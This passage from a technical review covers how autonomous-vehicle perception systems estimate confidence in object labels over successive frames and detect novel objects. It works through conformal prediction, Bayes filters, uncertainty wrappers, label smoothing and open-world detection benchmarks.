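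Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The developer chooses the error rate first, and the software outputs as many classes as it needs to stay within it. The result is a prediction set, such as {pedestrian, cyclist}. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that the method assumes nothing about the network and little about the data. The guarantee is what ensembles and dropout sampling lack, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes in applying the method to aircraft landing. The steps for a classifier are:

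1. Collect $n$ annotated examples that the network did not train on.
2. For each example, compute $s_i=1-c_{y_i}$, where $c_{y_i}$ is the score of the true class. A high $s_i$ means the network did badly.
3. Choose the permitted error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1.
4. Sort the $s_i$ from lowest to highest and take the threshold

$$\hat q = s_{(r)},\qquad r=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

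5. For a new object, output every class $k$ with $1-c_k\le\hat q$.

With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th lowest value. If it is 0.72, every class with a score of at least 0.28 enters the set. Scores of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.12 for vehicle give {pedestrian, cyclist}. Scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 give {pedestrian} alone. The $n+1$ in the formula corrects for the limited number of examples. It also means that for $\alpha=0.01$ and fewer than 99 examples, $r$ exceeds $n$, so the guarantee holds only if the set includes every class.

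The set contains the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over all objects. If nine in ten objects are vehicles, the system can reach 90% by covering 95% of vehicles and only 45% of pedestrians. Using a separate threshold for each true class fixes this. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) notes that this gives much stronger guarantees but needs a calibration set for every class. Splitting by darkness and distance as well multiplies the number of calibration sets needed.

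The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, coverage varies from one calibration set to another with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. A developer who needs at least 90% coverage from the threshold installed in the fleet should set a higher target or collect more examples.

### Why successive frames break the guarantee

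The guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means shuffling the calibration examples together with the new one would not change their joint probability. A new object in unfamiliar weather breaks this condition, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that coverage may then fail. Some versions of the method adjust the threshold during operation, but they need the true answer to do so, as *ELLIPSE* points out, and a vehicle doesn't have it.

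Frames of the same object are not independent, even in familiar weather. A pedestrian beside a parked van looks much the same in thirty successive frames, so a network that misclassifies one frame will probably misclassify the next. A calibration set of 10,000 frames from 100 pedestrians may therefore contain little more information than 100 independent examples. Frame-level coverage is also a poor guide to any one object. Coverage of 90% could mean that the prediction set omits the true class in a tenth of each pedestrian's frames, or in every frame of one pedestrian in ten.

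One repair is to calibrate on whole tracks. Each track's score is the largest value of $1-c_y$ in any frame after the deadline set by the time budget, where $c_y$ is the score of the true class in that frame. The same formula then gives the threshold, with tracks in place of frames. If the tracks are exchangeable, the set contains the true class in every one of those frames for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of objects. This matches the repaired requirement, which also applies to whole tracks. Because a single bad frame can now determine a track's score, the threshold rises and more sets contain several classes. Coverage of 99% for pedestrians also needs at least 99 independent pedestrian tracks, and 99.9% needs at least 999.

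### Combining frames by Bayes' rule

Several labels of one object contain more information than one, and Bayes' rule says how much. For two classes, the odds after a sequence of labels $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{pedestrian}\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)}{P(\text{vehicle}\mid \ell_1,\dots,\ell_n)}=\frac{P(\text{pedestrian})}{P(\text{vehicle})}\times\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(\ell_t\mid\text{pedestrian})}{P(\ell_t\mid\text{vehicle})},$$

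provided that the errors in different frames are independent once the true class is fixed.

In an invented example, the system labels a pedestrian "pedestrian" in 70% of frames and labels a vehicle "pedestrian" in 20%. It says "vehicle" in the rest. Each pedestrian label then multiplies the odds by $0.7/0.2=3.5$, and each vehicle label by $0.3/0.8=0.375$. Three pedestrian labels and two vehicle labels give

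$$3.5^3\times0.375^2\approx 6.03.$$

From an even prior, the probability of a pedestrian is $6.03/7.03$, or 0.86.

The result depends on the prior. If the software assumes that only one object in ten is a pedestrian, the same five labels give 0.40. A low prior for pedestrians away from crosswalks would repeat, in the classifier, the assumption that Uber had built into its path predictor. The order of the labels does not affect the result. Two vehicle labels followed by three pedestrian labels give 0.86, and so do three pedestrian labels followed by two vehicle labels, although the first sequence looks like a correction and the second like a new error.

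The larger problem is independence. If the five frames carry only as much information as two independent ones, the combined evidence should count for two-fifths as much:

$$6.03^{2/5}\approx2.05,$$

which gives a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.86.

A standard formula for averages of correlated measurements gives a rough idea of the number of effective frames. If every pair of frames has correlation $\rho$, then

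$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

When the correlation between frames is $\rho=0.375$, five frames provide as much evidence as two independent ones. However many frames follow, they never provide more evidence than $1/\rho$, or about 2.7, independent frames. An unbroken run of pedestrian labels therefore raises the probability to at most about 0.97, while the formula that assumes independence passes 0.99 after four frames. In practice, the correlation weakens as the vehicle approaches and the view changes, so a long track does add new evidence. Engineers can estimate the correlation from reference tracks, separately for different distances and lighting conditions.

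Ignoring the correlation also makes errors persist. Suppose a pedestrian gets ten "vehicle" labels in a row while a parked car hides her legs. The formula that assumes independence cuts the probability of a pedestrian from 0.5 to about 0.00005. When the view clears, raising the probability back above 0.5 takes eight correct labels in a row, which is 0.8 seconds at 10 Hz.

### Learning how noisy each class is

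A Bayes filter can also combine the scores instead of the labels. *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification* (Omidshafiei, Lopez et al., 2016) shows how such a filter can reach high confidence in the wrong class. The filter multiplies each class's running probability by the latest score, divided by the prior. As an invented example, suppose the scores for three classes stay at 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for 50 frames. Although the scores barely differ, a filter that starts from an even prior reaches 99% for the first class.

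Their method first estimates how noisy the scores are for each true class. A noise parameter $\theta_c$ is low for a class that the network finds hard and high for one it finds easy. With three classes, the probability density of a set of scores, if the true class is $c$, is

$$(\theta_c+1)(\theta_c+2)\,x_c^{\theta_c},$$

where $x_c$ is the score of class $c$. Take three classes with $\theta$ of 1, 6 and 20, and a frame in which each score is one third. The densities are 2, 0.08 and about 0.0000001, so from an even prior the first class has a probability of 96%. Objects of the other two classes would almost never produce such an undecided result, so the indecision is itself evidence.

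The method estimates the parameters from scores without annotations. It shares information between classes, so when poor light affects one class, the expected scores for the others also fall. In simulations, it found the right class in all 2,000 trials after 10 observations, while the alternatives needed four to five times as many observations to match it. The simulations favoured the method because the scores came from the kind of distribution it assumes.

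The test on a small drone is more persuasive. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained a classifier on three objects in a well-lit room, then changed the lighting and background. For one object, another drone, the classifier's scores were nearly equal. The ordinary Bayes filter became confident that the object was a cleaning robot, and its probability for the true class approached zero. The new method identified the drone after seven frames. The ordinary filter's estimate barely changed even when the light improved and the scores began to favour the true class.

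But the method still treats the frames as independent once the class and its noise are known. It protects against a class that is hard for the network to recognize, but not against a long run of confident errors with one cause, such as a parked car blocking the view. The evidence also comes from only three objects in a laboratory.

### Uncertainty wrappers for a series of frames

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, avoid the independence assumption by measuring how often labels are wrong for sequences of a given kind. They use an uncertainty wrapper, which is software around a classifier that estimates the chance of a wrong output without using the network's internals. It bases the estimate on conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts past cases into groups with similar conditions, and each group's observed error rate, plus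 a statistical margin, becomes the estimate for new cases in that group. Domain experts can read and check the tree.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, extend this to a series of images of one traffic sign. The output is a majority vote over all labels so far, with ties going to the tied class that appeared most recently. The tree receives four further facts about the series:

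- the share of labels that agree with the vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different labels that have occurred
- the sum of the single-frame certainties of the labels that agree with the vote

The data came from 1,307 approaches to German traffic signs, each with about 30 images. The researchers used 522 approaches for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. Since the images had no weather records, they used software to add nine kinds of degradation, including rain, haze, backlight and motion blur, in combinations based on German weather and street data. They applied 28 of these combinations to each calibration and test approach, and cut each resulting series to ten successive images from a random starting point.

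The classifier alone was wrong on 7.89% of images. Voting reduced the error rate to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. It made no difference to the first two images, because a tie goes to the later image's label.

They then compared ways to estimate the uncertainty of the vote. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so a lower score is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score caused by stating too little uncertainty.

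| Output and estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single images, single-frame estimate | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, estimate from the latest image | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, timeseries-aware wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the uncertainty estimates for each image assumes that their errors are independent. Three images with an uncertainty of 8% each would give a combined uncertainty of 0.05%. In the test, this rule had a slightly better Brier score than the latest image's estimate but was more than a hundred times as overconfident. A developer who looked only at the Brier score would have preferred the more dangerous estimate. Using the highest uncertainty in the series avoided overconfidence, but was so cautious that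 it lost much of the benefit of voting.

The wrapper did best in both respects. It reached its best Brier score using only the share of agreeing labels and the sum of certainties, and adding the other two facts did not improve the score. For 65.9% of cases, it gave its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%, at a stated confidence level of 99.9%.

The 0.72% bound should be treated with caution, because reaching it at 99.9% confidence takes more than 950 independent cases even with no errors, and the calibration data contain only 392 approaches. The 28 weather settings for each approach add some information, but ten images of one sign under one setting add much less than ten separate signs would. If each approach counts as one case, the lowest possible bound is about 1.7%. This problem affects the guarantee but not the comparison between rules, because all the rules were tested on the same images.

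Confidence in a label is also easier to estimate for traffic signs than for road users, because a sign does not move or change class. Groß and colleagues clear the stored series when the object's location indicates a new sign. In a vehicle, a tracker that starts a new track whenever the label changes would clear the series just when the earlier labels matter most. But if the series were kept when a pedestrian mounts a bicycle, the old labels would count against the new, correct one.

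### Steadying the label

A confidence estimate does not determine which label the planner receives. Developers often make this label change less often, but every method adds a delay or increases the risk of keeping a wrong class.

| Method | Delay at 10 Hz | How a wrong class persists |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the last 5 frames | 0.2 s after a change | a burst of 3 or more wrong frames passes through |
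| Majority vote over the whole track | grows with the age of the track | early errors outvote later correct labels |
| Hysteresis: switch after 5 matching frames | at least 0.4 s | flicker prevents the switch to the right class |
| Latch: lock the label once it is confident | none once locked | until a rule releases it |
| Training loss against changes | none | the network learns a steady wrong label |

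A vote over the last few frames has a fixed delay, but it removes only short errors, and it corrected very few errors in the Lyft data. A vote over the whole track removes longer errors but responds slowly because old labels still count. If a distant pedestrian gets 20 "vehicle" labels before the classifier labels her correctly, the vote needs 20 correct labels to change, which takes about two seconds. That exceeds the 1.9-second budget in the earlier example with gentle braking. Groß and colleagues limited each series to ten images, which hides this effect.

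Hysteresis requires stronger evidence to change a label than to keep it. A common form requires several matching labels in a row. If errors are independent and 70% of labels are correct, getting five correct labels in a row takes 16.5 frames on average, or about 1.6 seconds. A rule that adds up evidence, such as the Bayes filter above, would reach 0.95 confidence in roughly six frames under the same assumptions, because one wrong label reduces its total without resetting it.

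The closest published comparison concerns whether a track exists, rather than what its label is. *Analyzing Track Management Strategies for Multi Object Tracking*, by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, compares rules for accepting a new track in simulated traffic where some vehicles share their detections. One rule counted detections, another required them in succession, and a third kept a running confidence that rose with each match and fell by 0.075 in every step. In sparse motorway traffic with a quarter of vehicles sharing data, average precision was about 16% for the simple count, no more than 9% for successive detections and 25% for the running confidence. The order was the same at a road crossing, but the differences were smaller. Overall precision was low because many objects were hidden. The reason for the ranking should still apply to labels, because a rule that restarts after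 each interruption works worst when interruptions are frequent.

Latching is the most drastic method. The traffic-sign software in *Beyond Benchmarks* latches a sign's name. The strictest smoothing in the surgical study by Athreya and colleagues was also a form of latch, and it missed about one arrival in six. Latching is more dangerous if the confidence that triggers it is calculated without accounting for correlation between frames. Suppose software locks a label at a confidence of 0.95, calculated as if frames were independent, when five frames carry only as much information as two independent ones. The true probability is then about 0.76, so nearly one locked label in four is wrong.

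A latched label must therefore be reversible, so software can cap the running evidence. In the two-class example, a cap of 0.95 lets three correct labels in a row overturn a wrong class, instead of the eight needed after the burst described earlier. Omidshafiei and colleagues use only the latest 12 frames when the drone moves among several objects. Developers can also require different numbers of frames for different changes, so that a label changes to "pedestrian" after two frames but away from it only after ten. This accepts more needless braking to reduce the risk of a collision.

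*Albireo* offers recent evidence on how long software should bridge a gap, though the gaps it studies are missed detections. It bridges at most two frames to avoid the stale boxes that persisted with longer windows, although the paper gives no figures for those windows. On 200 dashcam recordings, this bridging raised average precision from about 0.58 to 0.62, the largest gain from any part of the system. The recordings run at five frames a second, so two frames last 0.4 seconds, while a window of eight frames, which lowered accuracy, lasts 1.6 seconds. *Albireo* therefore treats the limit as a short duration to be adjusted to how objects move in each application, and it makes no safety-critical guarantees.

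Unlike a held bounding box, a correct held label stays correct when the object moves and becomes wrong only if the object itself changes. But a label that was wrong from the start does more harm the longer the software holds it. The time budget should therefore set the limit on bridging, and the software should flag held labels to the planner.

Developers can also train the network to change its label less often by adding a loss term that penalizes different class scores for the same object in two images. *Bridging Images and Videos* (Woo, Park et al., 2022) introduces such a term to prevent "semantic flicker between similar classes" in a tracker with hundreds of classes. The term adds no processing time in operation. But a network can also keep the penalty low by repeating the same error, so developers should check the longest run of wrong labels as well as the number of label changes. The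 videos in that work have one annotated frame per second, so it provides little evidence about flicker at 10 Hz.

### Which estimates can support a safety claim

A confidence score can rank cases perfectly and still be useless as an estimate of how often labels are correct. If a system gave every wrong label a confidence of 0.98 and every right one 0.99, sorting by confidence would separate them completely, but the wrong labels would appear to be right 98% of the time. The evidential detector's results on box position, the spread of an ensemble, the variation under dropout sampling and the raw softmax score are all useful only for ranking. Developers can use them to choose recordings for annotation or to make the vehicle more cautious, but should not enter them in a safety case as probabilities.

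A confidence figure can support a claim about how often labels are wrong if the developer has compared it with outcomes on separate tracks from the operational design domain. The comparison must cover each response group and condition that matters, and allow for the number of independent tracks. Calibrated scores, prediction sets and uncertainty wrappers can all meet these requirements, but most published results do not, because they count frames instead of tracks, use artificial weather or average over classes. Track-level prediction sets come closest in form, but no public driving study discussed here has tested them on labels over time.

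A 99% set for pedestrians can omit the right class for up to one pedestrian in a hundred at some point after the deadline, which is far too many unless the vehicle can respond safely without the right class. Even the 99% figure is unsupported in conditions that the calibration data did not include, such as fog. All of these estimates also start from a detection, so they give no probability for a pedestrian the system has not detected.

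## Recognising objects that fit no trained class

Confidence estimates for a label assume that the object's true class is one the network was trained on. If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, a prediction set for a horse cannot contain the right answer, whatever error rate the developer chose. For a novel object, one whose class the network never learned, the system has to recognise that none of its classes fits, or at least detect that something is there.

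### Why detectors miss or misname novel objects

A standard detector scores each candidate box only for the classes in its class set, so it has no output for any other object. Training makes this worse because the images usually contain unannotated objects, and most training methods treat every unannotated region as background. The network therefore learns to give such objects low scores. A novel object that closely resembles a known class may still get a high score and that class's label, but the score threshold removes objects that resemble no known class.

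Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, trained a camera detector on 20 classes and tested it on images with 15,704 objects from other classes. For 32.7% of these objects, no candidate box overlapped the object well enough to count as a match. The other 67.3% had a matching box, and the detector gave each one a known label because it had no others. It labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases. The researchers counted these labels before applying a score threshold, so in operation the threshold would remove some of the mislabelled objects from the output.

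*Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) measures how far the confidence scores of one group would have to shift, on average, to match those of another. The distance was 0.53 between known objects and background, but only 0.13 between novel objects and background. A confidence threshold that removes background will therefore also remove many novel objects. Those that pass the threshold pose a different danger, because networks often misclassify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, as Henne and colleagues note.

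Missed and misnamed objects need separate figures because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other. Raising the detector's confidence threshold turns misnamed objects into missed ones, and lowering it does the opposite. The consequences also differ. If the detector labels a fallen tree "car", the planner still has an obstacle in the right place, but if the detector misses the tree, the planner has nothing to avoid unless another sensor detects it. The label "car" is more dangerous for a horse than for a tree, because a horse can walk into the lane and the label leads to a wrong prediction of its path.

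### Metrics and a small confusion table

In this invented example, two detectors process the same 1,000 known and 100 novel objects. They give identical results for the known objects.

| Objects | Correct known label | Wrong known label | "Unknown" | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 known, either detector | 900 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 100 novel, detector A | – | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| 100 novel, detector B | – | 10 | 40 | 50 |

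Unknown recall is the share of novel objects that the detector finds and labels "unknown", and it is 40% for both A and B. The absolute open-set error is the number of novel objects given a known label, which is 35 for A and 10 for B. These two figures favour B even though it misses twice as many objects as A, so a safety report should also include the number of missed objects, shown in the last column.

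A related measure, wilderness impact, divides the number of misnamed novel objects by the number of known-object detections given a known label. For detector A this is 35/920, or 3.8%. Doubling the number of novel objects in the test would double the result, so it depends as much on the test as on the detector.

An "unknown" output also reduces accuracy on known objects. If the same detector without this output labels 920 of the known objects correctly, then adding the output lowers known-class accuracy by two percentage points.

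Some methods score every pixel for novelty instead of drawing boxes. The usual measure for these is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. Engineers set the threshold so that it flags 95% of the pixels on novel objects, then calculate

$$\text{FPR}_{95}=\frac{\text{ordinary pixels flagged}}{\text{all ordinary pixels}}.$$

The 95% refers to pixels, so a method can reach it by covering large objects and missing several small ones completely.

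### Four ways to detect a novel object

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | class scores or internal values of a trained network | a number for each object or pixel | unfamiliar streets or weather raise the score of ordinary things | little computing, sometimes a small extra model |
| Detector with an unknown class | camera image | boxes labelled with a known class or "unknown" | labels background "unknown", or gives look-alikes a known name | usually full retraining, some known-class accuracy |
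| Hierarchical classifier | internal values for a detected object, plus a class tree | a class or a broader group | wrong group, or one too broad to be useful | a suitable tree and a small extra model |
| Class-independent detection | lidar points or an occupancy grid | occupied space without a name | misses low or distant objects, reports exhaust fumes as solid | a suitable sensor, but no class annotations |

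#### Novelty scores

The simplest novelty score is one minus the highest softmax score. It discards useful information, because softmax depends only on the differences between the network's raw outputs. Raw outputs of 9 and 7 give the same softmax scores as 2 and 0, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case. Using the highest raw output instead keeps this information. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports an FPR95 of 56% with softmax and 36% with raw outputs on Lost&Found, a German dataset of small objects on the road.

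Other scores use values from inside the network. NAN-SPOT, the method in *Beyond Known Objects*, starts with a hidden layer that represents each candidate object as a list of numbers $z$. It divides the total size of these numbers by how many of them are positive:

$$\text{NAN}(z)=\frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\#\{i:z_i>0\}}.$$

For the values 3, 0, 1 and 0, the result is 4/2, or 2. The score is usually higher for objects, including those of a novel class, than for background, but it is also high for small fragments and boxes at the edge of the image. A small model therefore combines the score with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. If the model's output indicates an object but confidence in every known class is below 0.25, the label is "unknown".

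Training this small model took about a minute, whereas retraining the comparison detectors took 140 to 476 hours of processor time. But the small model learned from about 400 images in which people had annotated novel objects, and the other detectors had no such annotations. The hidden-layer score matters less than the method's name suggests, since removing it lowered unknown recall only from 39.2% to 37.4%.

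Developers can also train the network to produce uncertain scores for unfamiliar objects. In *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022) trained a network to spread its scores widely over the classes for anomalous objects. This method outperformed others of the time. Its success on the road depends on whether the new objects it encounters resemble the anomalous objects used in training.

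#### Detectors with an unknown class

An open-set detector can label an object "unknown". An open-world detector can also learn new classes later, once people have annotated them. The unknown output is hard to train because there are no examples of unknown objects. Many earlier detectors create their own examples from regions that look like objects but match no annotation.

NEST shows that keeping a novel object in the final selection may be harder than finding it. NEST first added an output to the detector for everything outside the known classes, including background. The detector then placed a good box on 61% of the novel objects and labelled it "unknown", but discarded all these boxes in its final selection, which keeps 100 per image. Only 0.5% of novel objects remained after this selection. Background boxes filled the places because the network gave a higher "unknown" score to a patch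 of sky than to a zebra, which looks like a known class, the horse.

Ranking the least certain unknown boxes first, instead of last, raised unknown recall to 37.6%. The developers then trained a separate part of the network to predict how well a box fits an object of any class. Selecting boxes by this prediction raised unknown recall to 43.5%. Average precision on known classes was 62.4%, compared with 63.3% for the version without an unknown output.

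That small loss depends on correcting the network's bias towards "unknown", which arises because at least 95% of the training examples for the class output fall outside the known classes. In a separate test, removing the correction lowered known-class precision by 7.5 points and raised unknown recall by only 0.6 points.

#### Falling back to a broader class

A hierarchical classifier arranges classes in a tree and gives the most specific answer it can support. It might label an unfamiliar three-wheeled cycle "road user" instead of "unknown". *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that should yield to an unknown animal but drive around unknown debris.

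One simple design starts at the top of the tree and moves down while its confidence stays above a threshold. NEST instead represents each class as a region in the space of the detector's internal values, and each group as a mixture of its members' regions:

$$p_g(z)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{j=1}^{n_g}\mathcal N(z;\mu_j,\,v_j+\Delta_g).$$

Here $z$ describes the object, $n_g$ is the number of members, and each member $j$ has a normal distribution with centre $\mu_j$ and spread $v_j$. The extra spread $\Delta_g$ allows for members the network has never encountered. The software learns $\Delta_g$ by repeatedly hiding a known class. When "giraffe" is hidden, for example, the right answer for a giraffe becomes "animal".

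In a test with 60 known and 20 novel classes, NEST put 49.5% of the novel objects it found into the right group, compared with 45.4% for the threshold method on the same objects. Without the extra spread, NEST's figure fell to 37.5%. When the novel objects it missed are also counted, NEST grouped 26.7% correctly, so a planner could not rely on the group for most novel objects.

The class tree used in this test also groups objects in ways that do not suit driving. It comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and its vehicle group includes bicycles, buses and aeroplanes. A planner that falls back on a group such as "road user" must allow for the group's most vulnerable and least predictable member, as it must with the classes derived from road law.

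#### Detecting occupied space

Lidar clustering, described in the first section, removes ground points and groups the rest. An occupancy grid reaches a similar result by dividing the surroundings into cells and estimating whether each one contains something solid. After each sweep, the software uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that a cell is occupied, as it does for a series of labels. As an invented example, suppose an occupied cell returns a lidar point in 60% of sweeps and a free cell in 5%. Each return multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.05=12$, so a cell that starts with a 10% probability of being occupied reaches 94% after two returns if their errors are independent. The calculation never uses a class, so it works equally well for a horse, a sofa or a pedestrian whose label keeps changing.

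Lidar detection that doesn't rely on trained classes avoids the limits of the class set, but it has physical limits. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the gap between them is about 25 centimetres at 73 metres, the distance at which the car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 3 m/s², must have detected an obstacle. A tyre lying flat can fit between two beams in some sweeps, and a ground filter may remove the few points it returns. Lidar can also detect things that are not solid. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) gives the example of exhaust fumes on a cold day, which are easy to identify in a camera image.

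Some systems use a neural network to estimate occupancy from camera images. The network needs no class names, but it may still fail on shapes or surfaces missing from its training data.

### Current results

The best published pixel scores on road scenes are very good. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a widely used benchmark, has one set of images with anomalies anywhere in the scene and another with obstacles on the road. *OoDDINO* (2025) first detects whole objects that seem out of place, then selects pixels within them. This reduced FPR95 from 11.7% to 7.8% on the anomaly images and from 0.6% to 0.06% on the obstacle images.

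Results on video are less encouraging. Rai and colleagues adapted SAM 2, a large general-purpose model for outlining objects in video, trained it on German street scenes and tested it on four datasets. In the table, the obstacle score combines the share of whole obstacles found with the share of flagged regions that are real obstacles. Consistency measures whether obstacle and background pixels stay correctly classified over successive frames.

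| Dataset and country | FPR95 | Obstacle score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS, Germany | 3.7% | 28.1% | 43.3% |
| Lost&Found, Germany | 6.2% | 14.7% | 54.2% |
| LidarSOD, India | 25.6% | 3.3% | 40.5% |
| AsRO, China | 3.9% | 0.5% | 8.3% |

The model had the lowest FPR95 of the methods tested on each dataset. But obstacles fill only about 0.02% of the pixels in AsRO. When the model flags 95% of obstacle pixels, it also flags 3.9% of the others, so only about one flagged pixel in 200 belongs to an obstacle. This is why a model with a good pixel score can have an obstacle score near zero.

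Using several frames did not always make the output steadier either. On SOS, the simple score based on the highest raw output reached 60.2% consistency without using earlier frames. On the Indian roads, Rai and colleagues observed many false positives from every method, and more at night.

Open-world benchmarks mostly use everyday photographs and treat some familiar classes as unknown. M-OWODB and R-OWODB both start with 20 known classes, which are chosen at random in R-OWODB. COCO-Open has 80 known classes and 1,853 annotated novel objects. The table compares NEST and NAN-SPOT with several earlier detectors.

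| Benchmark | Detector | Unknown recall | Known labels on novel objects | Known-class average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-OWODB | RandBox | 10.6% | 4,498 | 61.8% |
| M-OWODB | PROB+OWOBJ | 23.6% | 3,102 | 61.4% |
| M-OWODB | NEST | 43.5% | 4,376 | 62.4% |
| R-OWODB | OrthogonalDet | 14.4% | 2,018 | 53.9% |
| R-OWODB | NEST | 42.5% | 1,779 | 52.6% |
| COCO-Open | CAT | 9.6% | 4,131 | 49.9% |
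| COCO-Open | HYP-OW | 37.5% | 881 | 48.6% |
| COCO-Open | NAN-SPOT | 39.2% | 308 | 49.3% |

Even the best detectors label fewer than half of the novel objects "unknown". On M-OWODB, NEST finds far more of them than PROB+OWOBJ but also labels more of them as a known class. A single combined score would hide this difference. CAT gave 4,131 wrong labels to 1,853 objects, so the count of wrong labels can include several detections of one object. A developer who needs an error rate should count each object once. Figures from COCO-Open are not comparable with the others because its tests require boxes to fit more tightly.

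Another weakness of unknown recall is that false detections do not lower it. Researchers accept this because many real objects in the images are not annotated, so they can't tell which detections are false. But as *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out, a detector can then raise its recall by reporting more unknown objects. Many tests therefore allow at most 100 detections per image. NEST's developers left out two recent competitors that do not keep to a fixed number of detections, including the one in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026).

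On R-OWODB, NEST's recall fell from 42.5% to 12.2% when its developers limited it to as many unknown detections as RandBox, about five per image. RandBox's recall was 10.5%. A vehicle cannot brake for dozens of doubtful objects in every frame, so NEST's 12.2% recall is more relevant to driving than its 42.5%.

### Whether vision-language models have changed the picture

Vision-language models learn from large collections of images and text, so they cover far more kinds of objects than a driving dataset does. An open-vocabulary detector uses such a model to find the objects named in a text prompt. This works well when the target is known in advance, as Zhang and colleagues note in *NEST*, but nobody can name an unforeseen object in the prompt. Even a very long list of names is still a set of classes. A general prompt such as "obstacle" avoids the list, but the model must then determine what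 counts as an obstacle, which is the original problem.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares image regions with text descriptions of known classes and suppresses alarms where a region matches one, which reduces false alarms in the background. The paper reports the best results so far on three road benchmarks, including SegmentMeIfYouCan. This is a useful improvement to a novelty score, but the model still has to determine whether an unfamiliar object matches a familiar description.

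Another proposal is to have a vision-language model observe the scene alongside the main perception system. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is a pre-deployment feasibility study of this idea, with low delay as one of its aims. An observer that identifies an obstacle too late cannot help the vehicle stop. Searching recordings for unusual objects has no such time limit, so developers could already use these models for that. On present evidence, vision-language models have improved the tools for finding novel objects, but perception systems still need an "unknown" label.

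### Fast and slow classification

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a network trained only on images of objects can never classify road users perfectly. A cyclist is a person riding something with wheels and propelling it by their own effort, and no fixed appearance covers every case. Typical cyclists look alike, so a network can learn to recognise them quickly. An atypical one, such as a rider on an unusual machine, may require reasoning about what the parts are and how they relate. Their proposed architecture, modelled on human perception, has a separate process for each task:

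1. An object normalizer converts the image of a detected object into a form that does not depend on viewing angle, lighting or partial occlusion.
2. A fast classifier, which is a neural network, compares the result with typical examples of each class and gives a label with a confidence.
3. If confidence is too low and time remains, a slow process considers alternative classes.
4. The slow process tests each alternative with yes-or-no questions about the image, which fast classifiers answer. If an answer is itself uncertain, the process can reason about that question in the same way.

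In one example, flowers on a bicycle frame confuse the fast classifier. The slow process can use a flower classifier to identify the decoration and conclude that it does not affect whether the rider is a cyclist. Otherwise, the fast classifier would have to learn every object that might appear with a bicycle.

When there is no time for reasoning, the fast classifier passes the planner a set of likely classes, similar to the prediction sets described earlier, and the planner looks for an action that is safe for all of them. This requires calibrated scores, and there may be no such action.

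The architecture divides the assurance work into parts that people can examine. Developers can inspect the typical examples used by the fast classifier and check the slow classifier's rules for contradictions. They can test the normalizer once and reuse it for several classifiers. Salay and Czarnecki expect such tests to remain valid when conditions change, because being an object is a more basic property than belonging to a class. The open-world results give some reason to doubt this, since detectors that learned what an object is from known classes still miss many objects from other classes.

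The paper proposes this architecture but reports no test of a complete system. The slow process starts only when the fast classifier is uncertain, so it never examines the most dangerous novel objects, those given a wrong label with confidence. For example, the electric-scooter rider mentioned earlier would never reach the slow process if confidently labelled "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki name the fast classifier's detection of unfamiliar inputs as a key remaining limitation. The architecture also starts with an image of an object, so it cannot recover an object that the detector missed.

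### What a benchmark can say about a fleet

The main objection to all these results is that researchers chose the novel objects. *RbA* (2022) reports that SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly set has 100 images and its obstacle set has 412, of which 85 show night or bad weather. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that the obstacles are of 31 types and were photographed in Germany and Switzerland. The "unknown" objects in AsRO are traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins, which any developer could have included in the class set.

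Even a perfect result would support only a weak claim. Suppose a detector recognises all 31 types, and that they are a random sample of the types a fleet will meet. The 95% upper limit on the share of types it fails to recognise is then

$$1-0.05^{1/31}\approx 9.2\%.$$

The object types are not a random sample, so even this limit does not apply. The network may also have seen similar objects in training. *OoDIS* (2024), a benchmark for separating individual anomalies, allows developers to train with COCO images as stand-ins for unknown objects. Large models such as SAM 2 were trained on millions of outlined objects, which may well include cones and dustbins.

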